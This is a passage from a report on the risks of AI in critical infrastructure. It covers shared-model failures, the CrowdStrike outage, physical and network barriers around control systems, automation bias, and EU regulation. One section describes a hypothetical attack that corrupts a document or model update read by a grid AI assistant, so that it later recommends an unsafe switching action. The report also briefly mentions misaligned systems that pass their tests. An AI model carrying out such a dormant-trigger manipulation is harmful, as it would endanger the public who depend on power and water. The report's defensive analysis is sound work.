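| Three suppliers, serving 7, 7 and 6 utilities | 97% | 0.03% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two suppliers, serving 10 each | 98% | 2% | 1 in 10,000 |
| One supplier | 99% | 1% | 1 in 100 |

Having two suppliers instead of one doubles the chance of losing at least half the utilities, because either supplier can now cause it, but makes losing all of them a hundred times less likely. This reduces the overall risk if the ten utilities still working can support the others, but not if losing ten is enough to bring down the whole grid. With three suppliers, no single failure can affect half the utilities.

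These figures are too optimistic if different suppliers' models share flaws. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. Correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Overlapping training data is one likely reason.

Part of this correlation comes from the questions themselves, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows more generally that whether models seem to agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect without any common influence. A utility therefore can't use the forecasting result to estimate how often two suppliers' models would fail together in a control room.

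Even a moderate overlap in the models' flaws would matter, however. If there are three suppliers and half of each model's 1% risk comes from a flaw they all share, the chance that ten or more utilities fail rises about 17-fold, from 0.03% to about 0.5%. That is roughly half the chance with a single supplier.

Products from different vendors can also share an underlying model, in which case switching vendors may change nothing, as *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* points out. A utility could buy an alarm agent from one company and a planning agent from another, and depend on a single model for both. It may be unable to find out how many of its neighbours do the same. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that individual firms in British finance can neither see the sector's shared dependence nor remove it through their own controls. The *International AI Safety Report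 2026* notes that a small number of models already underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education.

### From a corrupted document to a strained grid

The worked example assumes that a shared model fails everywhere at once. Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, examine how harm could instead spread from one place to another. Their August 2026 survey sorts evidence from 226 sources into five dimensions: capability emergence, infiltration pathways, cross-system propagation, control authority and response capacity. The scenario of the tired grid engineer illustrates how these fit together, but nobody has observed such an event.

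A transmission company uses a vendor's AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and advise its operators. The assistant looks up information in engineering manuals, incident tickets, notes on the grid's layout and advice from suppliers.

Capability emergence means AI gives attackers and defenders new abilities. In the scenario, AI helps the attacker prepare a manipulation aimed at this particular company.

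An attacker could compromise the AI assistant in a grid control room without breaking into the room, by corrupting a document the assistant consults or an update to its model. The tampering could have no effect until the grid is under stress, when the assistant would recommend an unsafe switching action.

Control authority concerns who really decides. The operator could refuse, but accepts the advice partly because it seems to follow the usual procedure.

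The effects then spread to other systems. The action may not break anything by itself, but it can change protection settings, or assumptions about which power stations should run, in ways that put more stress on neighbouring systems. Meanwhile, other tools that use the assistant's information repeat the mistake.

Response capacity is the ability to notice a problem, contain it and recover from it. In this case, the company takes a long time to diagnose the problem, partly because it has little experience with AI incidents and partly because it is unclear whether the company or the vendor is responsible for fixing it.

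Several things have to go wrong in this scenario. Checking where the document came from would have stopped the attack before the assistant read it. A quick simulation of the switching action might have exposed the danger, and a rule against reusing unverified advice would have kept the mistake from spreading. A label such as "data poisoning" describes how the attacker got in, but not why the neighbouring systems were harmed.

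The evidence is weakest for propagation, the dimension that matters most for wide damage. In their survey, Thapa and colleagues found 157 sources relevant to capability emergence but only 23 relevant to propagation, and they call the empirical evidence sparse. A source can count towards more than one dimension, and the numbers measure what researchers have written about, not how often things go wrong. They describe several plausible mechanisms for propagation. Software links can connect systems that are physically separate. Automated decisions can spread a disturbance faster than people can investigate it. Two AI protection systems that sit close together might also react to each other's corrections and make a disturbance worse.

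### RAND's simulated grid

One of the few attempts to quantify how AI could affect a whole grid is a paper from the research organisation RAND, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025). It adapts a 2020 mathematical model that treats a power grid as a game with two kinds of player. Generators choose how much power to produce, and load aggregators choose how much to take for their customers. Each player tries to do well for itself, but the model penalises everyone heavily when supply and demand don't match.

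At every step, some players lose their connection at random, and one randomly chosen player may change its decision if it is still connected. It picks an action *a* with probability proportional to exp(*T* × *u*(*a*)), where *u*(*a*) is its payoff from that action and *T* sets how strongly it favours the best action. A player therefore usually chooses well but occasionally makes a poor choice.

The RAND team tested four advantages that AI might give a player, one at a time. AI players could consider more actions, take more turns, lose their connection half as often, or pick the best action more reliably. For each advantage, the team increased the number of AI players from one of each kind to about a dozen, and ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each number of AI players.

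Only the wider choice of actions led to a worse outcome. Players without AI could consider only small changes to what they were already doing, while those with AI could consider every possible action. The grid performed well, according to the paper, "until a critical mass of AI-enabled operators begins to take hold". The best possible score for the grid's overall performance was close to zero. With a few AI players, the score rose and stayed high. With more, it rose faster, but a growing number of runs then slid towards a stable and much worse state, at about −4.5 million. None of the baseline runs that settled there recovered.

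The damage came from the AI players' mistakes, which were rare but large. A player with every action open to it could accidentally make an enormous change, and the next player often couldn't compensate. Players without AI also made mistakes, but these were small enough for others to correct, so these players acted as a buffer. RAND, in an article for general readers, blames the damage partly on operators without AI who struggled to make sense of the others' moves. The working paper's model doesn't include this confusion; it only prevents players without AI from making large adjustments.

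This is weak evidence about real AI. The model contains no AI system, and "AI-enabled" is just a label for players with more options. The same slide occurred in the baseline runs, where all players had every option without being labelled AI-enabled. The team could not fully reproduce the original model's results and tested only one decision-making algorithm. The simulated grid has no lines that overload or substations that fail, so it cannot have a cascading blackout, and a score of −4.5 million can't be converted into a number of homes without power. The working paper has not been formally peer reviewed.

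The simulations do support limiting how far any single decision can move the grid. When the team restricted AI players to small changes as well, the runs settled at about −970,000. That was far better than −4.5 million, but worse than the average of around −15,000 with only a few unrestricted AI players, so the limit had a drawback. Keeping AI out can have drawbacks too. In a separate RAND study, which modelled a bitterly cold week in Europe, AI that adjusted heating and cooling in large buildings more than doubled the grid's energy reserves, which makes blackouts less likely, and cut average costs by about 10%.

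### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-measured precedent for a real common-mode failure is a software update. On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Falcon, a program that protects its customers' computers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a feature for detecting attacks expected 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for months because the company's tests and earlier updates accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon never had to read it. The new file required a specific value. Falcon tried to read the missing input, went past the end of its data and crashed. Because Falcon runs deep inside Windows, the whole computer crashed too.

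CrowdStrike did not release the file in stages, though a staged release might have revealed the problem on a small number of machines. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the file was live from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, or 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

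CrowdStrike's update affected only a small share of computers, but it caused wide disruption because so many of them belonged to organisations that run essential services. *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike’s Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024), a briefing for the US Congress, lists emergency services, government, healthcare and transport among the affected sectors. Banks had trouble processing transactions, and Delta Air Lines cancelled more than 5,500 flights.

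The most detailed measurements come from hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports disruption at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34%. The team was already scanning hospitals' internet services to watch for ransomware. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including systems for viewing medical images and monitoring unborn babies. Most hospitals recovered within six hours, but about 8% of those whose recovery the team timed took more than two days. The network scans could not show whether any patients were harmed.

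Repairs took far longer than the 78 minutes CrowdStrike needed to withdraw the file, because staff had to fix many of the computers by hand, one at a time. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of Falcon installations on Windows were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% amounts to a full recovery, which took up to ten days.

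The power grid was almost unaffected. *Lessons Learned for Responsible Use of Cloud in the Cirrus Project* (Stolworthy, Morgan and Stewart, 2024) found that no electric utility suffered a physical impact and few had even an IT impact, although the loss of cloud services caused some problems. The grid operators for New York and much of the Midwest told Public Power Current on the day that their grids were running normally. A commentator on Energy Central gives much of the credit to the industry's security standards, which require utilities to test such updates before installing them. Utilities must also have backup control centres and practise switching to them every year. This is one person's explanation, but it makes sense, since a file that is live for 78 minutes cannot reach a company that waits a day. It is also encouraging for the claim that AI can be kept out of critical infrastructure,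 because enforced rules seem to have protected the grid from a fault that disrupted airlines and hospitals.

An AI failure would be more worrying than the CrowdStrike outage in some ways. A crashed computer is obvious, but a faulty AI adviser would keep producing fluent advice, so its users might take months to notice. A staged release would therefore help less, because the first customers would see nothing wrong. CrowdStrike's engineers traced the outage to a missing 21st input, which they could correct, but a fault in a model with billions of learned numbers may have no such exact cause.

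Other differences are reassuring. Falcon failed in the same way on every machine that loaded the file. A language model receives different information at each utility, and its output is partly random, so one flaw would probably cause different mistakes on different days. A provider outage or a trigger planted by an attacker would still affect every utility using the model at once. The pumps would keep running, though, if an AI that only gives advice stopped working.

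Recovery could be fast or slow. A provider that hosts a model in the cloud can replace it for all its customers in minutes, without anyone visiting a machine. But if operators have spent months acting on bad advice, engineers will have to find and check every setting the operators changed. That could take much longer than restarting computers, especially at utilities with poor records of what the AI recommended.

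### Which failures would stay local

A sceptic could reply that infrastructure is far less uniform than a fleet of identical Windows computers. Two waterworks may have pumps from different decades and controllers from different manufacturers. Physical protection also limits what software can do. A pressure-relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever command the control system sends. Thapa and colleagues accept part of this argument, noting that attackers who want to use techniques for attacking office computers against industrial equipment still need to understand its protocols, the physical process and the site's engineering.

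The sceptic is right about many kinds of failure. If a small model trained on one waterworks' records sets the wrong chlorine dose, the mistake could seriously harm that town, but it would not make other towns' models fail. Bad advice from a general-purpose model also stays local if it depends on a detail of one site, such as a mislabelled valve. So does a dangerous command to a machine with a separate, hard-wired limit. Slow mistakes, such as putting a pump too low on the maintenance list, usually leave time for someone to notice. Some failures would be widespread but minor, such as a shared model ceasing to draft letters at 500 utilities.

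Variety among utilities protects against widespread failure only if the part that fails differs from one utility to another. Twenty utilities with 20 kinds of pump still share a weakness if they all take advice from one AI model. Different models can also fail at the same time if they all handle the same event badly. A record heatwave, for example, may be unlike anything in any model's training data, and it reaches every utility in the region on the same day.

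Electricity is the clearest exception to the idea that infrastructure is local, because a disturbance travels through the wires. In July 2024, a fault on a single transmission line led customers' equipment to disconnect about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid at once, according to NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances*. That is about as much as a large power station produces. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* examines the case and focuses on data centres and similar customers, whose equipment is sensitive to changes in voltage. Grid operators had not expected the disconnection, since they had traditionally planned for a sudden loss of supply, not demand, on that scale.

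This happened because many machines reacted to the same disturbance in the same way. It didn't require a bad decision by an AI or a command sent to all the sites. Similar AI agents could create the same problem if utilities gave them the authority to react to grid conditions, even if each agent's response was sensible on its own.

Physical protection also tends to protect equipment better than it protects service. A relay that disconnects a line before it overheats prevents damage, but the customers on that line may still lose power. A grid with undamaged equipment can recover in hours or days instead of months, so many wide failures would be temporary. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a severe but recoverable disaster is very different from a permanent one, and that anyone who argues that a disaster would be permanent has to explain why recovery would fail.

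*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that a series of smaller disruptions could gradually weaken a society's systems until a modest shock causes a collapse. It illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, which shows that such a collapse is conceivable but not how likely it is. For infrastructure, the risk depends largely on whether operators recover fully between failures. For example, a region might keep four spare transformers and have to wait two years for a replacement. If five unrelated AI mistakes each destroyed a transformer within 18 months, the first four losses would cause short local blackouts, but there would be no spare to replace the fifth transformer.

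## Engineering limits on what AI can do inside infrastructure

An operator can make AI failures rarer and less damaging with restrictions that fall between banning AI entirely and handing it the controls. Each function in a plant can have its own level of restriction. The table shows six levels for a general-purpose model at a waterworks, from strictest to loosest.

| Arrangement | What the model may do | What it can still affect |
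|---|---|---|
| No general-purpose AI on site | Nothing | The plant's purchased software and outside advice |
| None in OT | Draft letters and work orders in the office | Plans that staff carry into the control room |
| Read-only access | Read a copy of the plant's data and report on it | What staff notice and believe about the plant |
| Advice with approval | Recommend a pump speed, which an operator enters | The pump speed, if the operator accepts bad advice |
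| Limited control | Change the pump speed within a fixed band | Anything harmful that the band allows |
| Full control | Send any command without approval | The whole process, except where separate protection steps in |

Equipment can enforce most of these arrangements, and an inspector can check that a cable is missing or that a controller rejects a forbidden command. Advice with approval is harder to inspect because it works only if a person checks the advice properly.

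Bounded deployment covers the three middle arrangements, from read-only access to limited control. Thapa and colleagues argue that it should be the default wherever AI is involved in high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible actions. They recommend separating the software that gives advice from the software that operates equipment, so that changing a setting cannot give a model control. The strong form of the exclusion claim requires one of the first two rows.

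### The December 2025 guidance

The main official advice on AI in operational technology is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA published it on 3 December 2025 with the FBI, America's National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand.

The agencies give examples of AI at each Purdue level. Sensors at level 0 supply data for models. Some modern controllers at level 1 run small, pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state. Models at level 2 look for early signs of faults, and those at level 3 predict maintenance needs or recommend actions to operators. Language models and agents appear only at levels 4 and 5, the business networks. But these are examples of established and potential uses, so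 installing a language model at level 2 would not break a rule. Emerson's new agents, which put recommendations on control-room screens, already work closer to the equipment than levels 4 and 5.

CISA and ASD's ACSC come closest to a prohibition when they write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". They mean physical safety, so the guidance clearly covers the decision to shut down an overheating boiler. It is less clear whether the guidance covers setting a pump schedule, which may be treated as a way to manage electricity costs even though a bad schedule could leave a town without water.

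Their reason is that such models may be unreliable and can hallucinate. That argument will weaken as models improve, but Carlsmith's concern about misaligned systems that pass their tests would not.

Most of the guidance is about how to connect AI to a plant safely. The agencies prefer designs in which the control network pushes data out to the AI, so the AI needs no standing connection into the plant. They want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. They also advise operators to keep an inventory of AI components and everything that depends on them, and to log each component's inputs and outputs. The logs should distinguish the AI from human users and other machines.

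Operators should also ask suppliers which AI features a product contains, where the models run, and whether the product works without a constant internet connection. Contracts should let the operator turn off certain AI features. Staff should know in advance how to bypass the AI, and the plant should return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI's performance falls below a set threshold.

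The agencies state that this guidance is voluntary, so any obligation has to come from laws and regulators. The guidance also assumes that operators will continue to integrate AI. NSA (2025) summarises one of its main points as integrating AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks, and the agencies tell operators to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. An operator could follow this advice and decide against AI every time, but apart from the sentence on safety decisions, the agencies name no function that should stay free of language models.

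### The barriers between a model and a pump

Suppose a town's water company pumps treated water to a tank on a hill, from which it flows down to homes. A general-purpose model in the company's office recommends how fast the pumps should run. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) reports a test of a similar arrangement in a simulated chemical plant, where an AI calculated the exact value for a controller and an operator entered it by hand.

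The model's data must first leave the control network. Network segmentation divides a site's computers into zones, and firewalls between the zones pass only approved kinds of traffic. Many sites also have a buffer zone between the control network and the office network, with a server that holds copies of plant data. The waterworks' historian sends tank levels and pump speeds to this server every minute, and the model reads them there.

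Network segmentation keeps the model, and anyone who hijacks it, from reaching the pump controller through an ordinary office connection. It doesn't protect against misuse of connections the firewall allows, such as a contractor's remote login, or against anything people carry in on a laptop or memory stick. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably got into an isolated network on a memory stick.

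A one-way link is stronger because it removes the return path. The hardware version, called a data diode, typically has a light source on the control network's end of an optical fibre and only a light sensor on the office end, so no signal can travel back. Even an attacker with complete control of the model could not send a command to the pump through the diode. Firewall settings can imitate a one-way link more cheaply, but a mistake or a skilled attacker can undo them.

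A data diode does not stop sensitive information from leaving the control network. The agencies warn that network diagrams, equipment lists and control logic are very valuable to attackers and stay useful for years, so an operator should be careful about what it sends to a model in someone else's cloud. The diode also does not filter out false readings. Software updates still have to enter the control network, usually by a route that needs its own protection.

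An operator reads the model's recommended pump speed, compares it with the control-room screen, and enters it or rejects it. This approval step can stop advice that conflicts with information the operator has but the model lacks, such as a phone call ten minutes ago reporting a burst pipe.

The controller then applies hard limits. It might refuse any speed outside a band of 40% to 90%, or any change of more than five percentage points a minute, whoever entered it. Such limits stop typing errors and extreme commands, and a similar restriction on AI players greatly reduced the damage in RAND's simulated grid. But a command within the limits can still be harmful, and anyone who can reprogram the controller can change the limits. Thapa and colleagues propose a broader set of limits that would also specify what an AI may observe and recommend, and when it must hand over to a person. They list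 this as a subject for future research, so operators can't buy it ready-made yet.

The last barrier is an independent safety shutdown system, with its own sensors, simple logic and means of stopping the equipment. If pressure in the main gets dangerously high, a separate switch cuts power to the pump, even if the controller, the operator or the AI commands it to keep running.

Safety shutdown systems need to be independent of the AI and of other computers. In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton to get into the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which were reachable from other computers. Giving an AI access to the shutdown system would create the same weakness. Shutdown systems also cover only the hazards their designers thought of, and stopping a water system's pumps to protect the pipes can leave the town without water.

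These barriers suit pumps and generators better than banks. A payment network has to receive a request and return an answer within seconds, so a one-way link is impossible. Its office computers also aren't clearly separate from its "equipment". Banks can still use some equivalents, such as a cap on the size of transactions an AI may approve.

### A night when the advice is wrong

At 10 p.m. the waterworks' tank is 60% full, with 3,600 cubic metres of water. The model forecasts that the town will use 200 cubic metres an hour overnight. It recommends a pump speed that delivers exactly that much, leaving the refill until midday, when solar power is cheap. But a factory has just started a night shift, and the town is using 500 cubic metres an hour.

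The data leaves the plant correctly, and the one-way link works as intended. The operator sees a tank at 60% and approves a recommendation that looks like last night's. The speed is within the controller's limits, but the tank then loses 300 cubic metres an hour.

At 4 a.m. the tank is down to 1,800 cubic metres, or 30%. An ordinary rule in the controller overrides the setting and runs the pumps at their full output of 700 cubic metres an hour, so the tank starts to refill. The model was wrong and the operator missed the mistake, but nobody in the town notices because a conventional program that works independently of the AI corrected it.

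Suppose the tank's level gauge also sticks at 60%. The model, the operator's screen and the controller's rule all rely on this gauge, so nothing happens at 4 a.m. The false reading even seems to confirm the forecast, because a steady level with 200 cubic metres an hour flowing in would mean the town is using 200.

Only a separate sensor can break this agreement. If the tank has a float switch at 25%, the switch starts a standby pump and sounds an alarm at 5 a.m., with enough water left for three hours at the night-time rate. Without the switch, the tank would be empty by 10 a.m., and probably earlier because people use more water in the morning. Loss of pressure can let contaminated groundwater into leaky pipes, so the company might have to tell the whole town to boil its water.

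Thapa and colleagues argue that the important measure for such a system is the time between the start of unsafe behaviour and its effective containment. Here that time is six hours with a working gauge and seven with the float switch. That delay is acceptable for a large tank, but an electricity grid can fail in seconds.

Other mistakes would get past more or fewer barriers. The controller would reject a recommended speed of 850% caused by a lost decimal point. If the model recommended 85% while a repair crew had a valve shut, the controller would allow it, and the pressure switch would have to stop the pump. A schedule that started and stopped the pumps too often would get past every barrier, because each command is harmless by itself, and would wear the pumps out years early.

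Replacing the approval step with limited control would have made no difference that night, but it might on a night when the operator had heard about the factory's new shift. The value of human approval therefore depends largely on whether the human has and uses information that the model lacks.

### How well people catch bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and to discount evidence against it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) measured it in a simulated control room, where 56 engineering students looked after a spacecraft's life-support system. A quarter worked unaided, and the rest had an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers warned the aided students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check its diagnoses.

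In one study, a diagnostic aid gave students 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Of the 42 students who had the aid, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 who worked without it, 13 identified the same fault correctly. In earlier studies with similar tasks, between 21% and 75% of people followed wrong advice.

Eleven of the 18 misled students had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings conflicted with the diagnosis, but those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than usual. Manzey and colleagues suggest that many of them looked at the readings without taking them in. A log showing that an operator had opened the right screens would therefore be poor evidence that the operator had checked them properly.

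The aid was still useful overall. Students diagnosed nearly 100% of the ordinary faults correctly with it, compared with 91% without it. If students accepted 43% of its wrong diagnoses and corrected the rest, the aid would have to be wrong about a fifth of the time before it caused more mistakes than it prevented. But a shared model can give many plants the same wrong diagnosis. If 20 plants received one, about nine would follow it at this rate, whereas only one or two unaided operators would get that fault wrong. Human approval would roughly halve the size of such a common-mode failure, which is a real benefit but much less protection than "a human approves everything" suggests.

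Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, found the same pattern in an air traffic control task, where people made more errors with wrong advice than with no advice.

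Other results are much better. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers caught most of an AI's mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost by trusting it too much. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that wrong AI advice overturned pathologists' correct judgements in only about 7% of cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so a utility can't rely on a figure measured in a hospital. None of these experiments tested experienced plant operators with a frontier model, whose fluent explanations might make its mistakes easier to spot or more persuasive.

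Time pressure makes people less accurate with or without an aid. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy was 90.4% under low time pressure and 83.7% under high. The pathologists did not follow wrong advice more often when they were hurried, but following it reduced their accuracy more.

AI may also help operators less when many alarms go off at once, which is when they most need help. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) analysed how 87 people, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. Some had an AI that detected faults early and suggested how to recover. In two simpler faults, they reacted and recovered faster than people with only prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures. In the third fault, which set off a flood of alarms, the AI did not significantly improve the outcome, but prioritising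 the alarms, a conventional technique, did reduce errors. Each group had only about 21 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the AI, but it suggests that a utility should fix its alarm system before buying an AI to interpret it.

The order in which people see information also matters. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage, and the aid offset the harm from time pressure only when its advice came after the person's own inspection. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar effect without the time limit. Seeing a model's two best answers helped people when the model was right but gave no significant benefit when it was wrong. People who worked on parts of the question without seeing the model's answers did not show this imbalance.

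At the waterworks, the operator could estimate overnight demand from a meter on the tank's outlet before seeing the AI's recommendation. The meter would read 500 cubic metres an hour, not 200. The agencies similarly advise training staff to check AI output against other sensors. But a proper independent estimate uses up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

Some evidence also counts against requiring human approval at all. Rieger and Manzey found that people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone, so removing the person would have improved the average result. Like Google's data-centre cooling, this finding supports giving narrow systems limited control over routine jobs. But a frontier model's average performance on ordinary days is weak evidence of what it would do in a rare emergency.

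People also lose practice. Students with the most automated aid, which carried out repairs once they confirmed the diagnosis, got slightly worse at stabilising the system by hand after two hours with it, while the other aided groups improved. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024) found that AI support improved performance and reduced workload, but could lower operators' awareness of the situation. The effects are small, but falling back to manual control relies on these skills, and a real operator might use the AI for years.

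### Influence that goes around the barriers

A barrier around OT keeps a model from acting on equipment, but not from influencing the people who design the equipment, choose its software and plan its future.

Safety engineering is the most worrying case. Before engineers build a shutdown system, they study what could go wrong and decide which hazards it must cover. Researchers have started to test whether language models can do part of this work, and *The Competence Shadow* (2026) examines how AI assistance affects it. Suppose a model drafts the waterworks' hazard study and leaves out a stuck level gauge. If the reviewers miss the omission, nobody installs the float switch, and the plant lacks the only barrier that would have worked when the gauge stuck. This can happen even if the model never has access to the control network.

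AI can also enter through purchased software, since a supplier may have used it to write part of a controller's program. The agencies advise operators to ask suppliers for a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components that should also show how AI is built into it. Thapa and colleagues note that the tools for making such lists for AI are still immature, and that knowing where a component came from does not prove that it behaves safely.

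AI used in planning affects infrastructure more slowly. If a company relies on a model's demand forecast and builds a tank of 4,000 cubic metres instead of 6,000, the float switch at 25% will leave two hours of water instead of three. If the pumps fail ten years later and the water runs out sooner, people probably won't think of it as an AI incident.

These slower routes give people much more time to find mistakes. An engineer can review a hazard study for weeks, and a second team can repeat it without AI. A model that influences a plant only through its design also cannot react to events. It could not, for example, wait for a heatwave and then switch off the pumps. Keeping general-purpose AI out of OT therefore removes the fastest kind of harm but still leaves AI with a good deal of influence.

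### What large and small operators can manage

There are few public figures on the cost of these barriers, but the work they require is fairly clear. A large electricity company usually has control engineers, a security team and a network already divided into zones. It can test an AI on a copy of its systems before using it, and it buys enough equipment to insist that suppliers let it turn AI features off. Its difficulty is scale, since it may have hundreds of sites with equipment from different decades. Thapa and colleagues also note that continuous operation leaves few opportunities to test or change anything.

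A small waterworks may have two operators and a contractor who logs in remotely. Such a plant could not realistically follow all of the agencies' advice on bounded deployment, which would require an inventory, logs that somebody reads, tests on separate equipment, simulated attacks and regular reviews with suppliers. Round-the-clock human approval would be even less realistic, because staffing one post at all times takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs before allowing for holidays.

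Leaving AI out of operational technology (OT) is much cheaper for a small operator than using it safely. A float switch and a timer can run a simple pump, and the savings from a better schedule may not cover the cost of supervising the model that produces it. The strictest limits on AI are therefore often the most practical for the operators with the least money, provided they can still buy equipment without built-in AI or turn the AI off.

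Small operators may have less power to insist on that, because a supplier has little reason to change a standard product for one town. Several towns could negotiate together or share an engineer who checks new equipment for AI features. They could also share a supervised AI service, but then a fault in the model could affect the advice all of them receive.

Employees may use AI without approval, known as shadow AI, even at a plant that has approved none, so Thapa and colleagues recommend giving them an approved alternative with logging and access controls. For a small waterworks, that could be an office assistant that helps with paperwork, is inexpensive to supervise, and has no connection to the plant's controls. But an operator on the night shift could still read its advice and type a new pump speed into the controller.

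## Laws and regulators' rules on AI in critical infrastructure

The advice from CISA and its partner agencies is voluntary, so a waterworks can ignore it without breaking the law. The main binding rules in Europe and the United States restrict particular uses of AI, levels of capability, suppliers or countries of origin. They do not bar general-purpose AI from essential services, and each approach leaves a different gap.

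| Rule | What it restricts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance from CISA and other agencies | Uses of AI in OT | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | AI that keeps infrastructure safe | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for the strongest models | Capability | Binding |
| North American grid standards | Access and changes to important grid computers | Binding |
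| US nuclear-plant rules | Who works the controls, and changes to the plant | Binding |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | AI that controls infrastructure | Binding, but with no penalty clause |
| Texas's 2021 infrastructure law | Country of origin | Binding |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Capability | Proposals in Congress |
| US-China statement on nuclear weapons | One military use | Political commitment |

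### What the European AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates uses of AI. It treats an AI system as "high-risk" if its maker intends it as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The Act allows the use of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. It prohibits a short list of practices, such as social scoring, and AI in infrastructure is not on that list. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), high-risk systems have to meet certain requirements, partly to encourage the use of AI in sensitive areas.

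Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* lists some of these requirements: risk management, good data practices, technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. The provider, usually the company that makes the system, must meet them before selling it. For infrastructure, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside body. The utility must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the AI seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the provider must report it within two days of finding out.

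Much of this resembles what CISA and its partners recommend, except that a company can be fined for ignoring these rules. Under the draft guidelines, however, the rules cover an AI system only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm and a national government has formally designated its operator as critical. A small waterworks without that designation would be outside the rules even if it used the same product as a large, designated one.

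The European Commission classes an AI sensor that monitors water pressure, for example, as high-risk under the EU AI Act, but not a tool that forecasts electricity demand. Tools that only optimise performance, or only defend against hackers, are also outside the category. Safety components in nuclear energy production are excluded too, because other European law covers them. The Act itself exempts military and national security uses.

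Some of the distinctions are hard to follow. The Commission treats a tool that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load or shutdowns as high-risk, but not a tool that warns the control centre of a coming outage so that operators can switch loads in time. It reasons that a false warning would not itself cause an outage. That may be true, but it doesn't account for outages the tool fails to predict, which operators who have come to rely on the warnings may not be looking for.

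Even more strangely, the Commission leaves out systems that forecast grid imbalances because their link to harm is indirect, though it accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead operators and affect the electricity supply. General-purpose AI mostly influences infrastructure indirectly, through advice, so this reasoning excludes many of the systems that matter most here.

The law may be broader than the draft guidelines, and a court would follow the law over the guidelines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act two months after the draft came out, confirms that tools for non-safety aspects of optimisation or convenience are not safety components. But it adds that any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety is one. By the draft's reasoning, the model that schedules pumps to save electricity is an optimisation tool. But if its failure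 could empty the tank and let contaminated water into the pipes, a regulator would have a good argument under the amended law that it is high-risk.

Under the draft, a provider cannot escape the high-risk category just by requiring a human to approve the AI's output, because the Commission treats human oversight as one of the duties that come with the category. The Commission also assesses linked agents as one system, so a company cannot avoid the rules by dividing a safety job among several agents that each do something harmless.

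A more serious weakness is that the category depends on the purpose the provider has declared. An ordinary chatbot does not become high-risk because an operator asks it about an alarm. If a utility formally gives a general-purpose model a safety role, the utility can legally become the provider and take on the provider's duties. The original developer would normally have to help, but the amended Act exempts developers that have clearly specified that their system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. The utility could then be responsible for documenting a model it cannot inspect. Many utilities would drop the plan, so the Act may keep some frontier models out of safety roles without prohibiting them.

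### The postponement to December 2027

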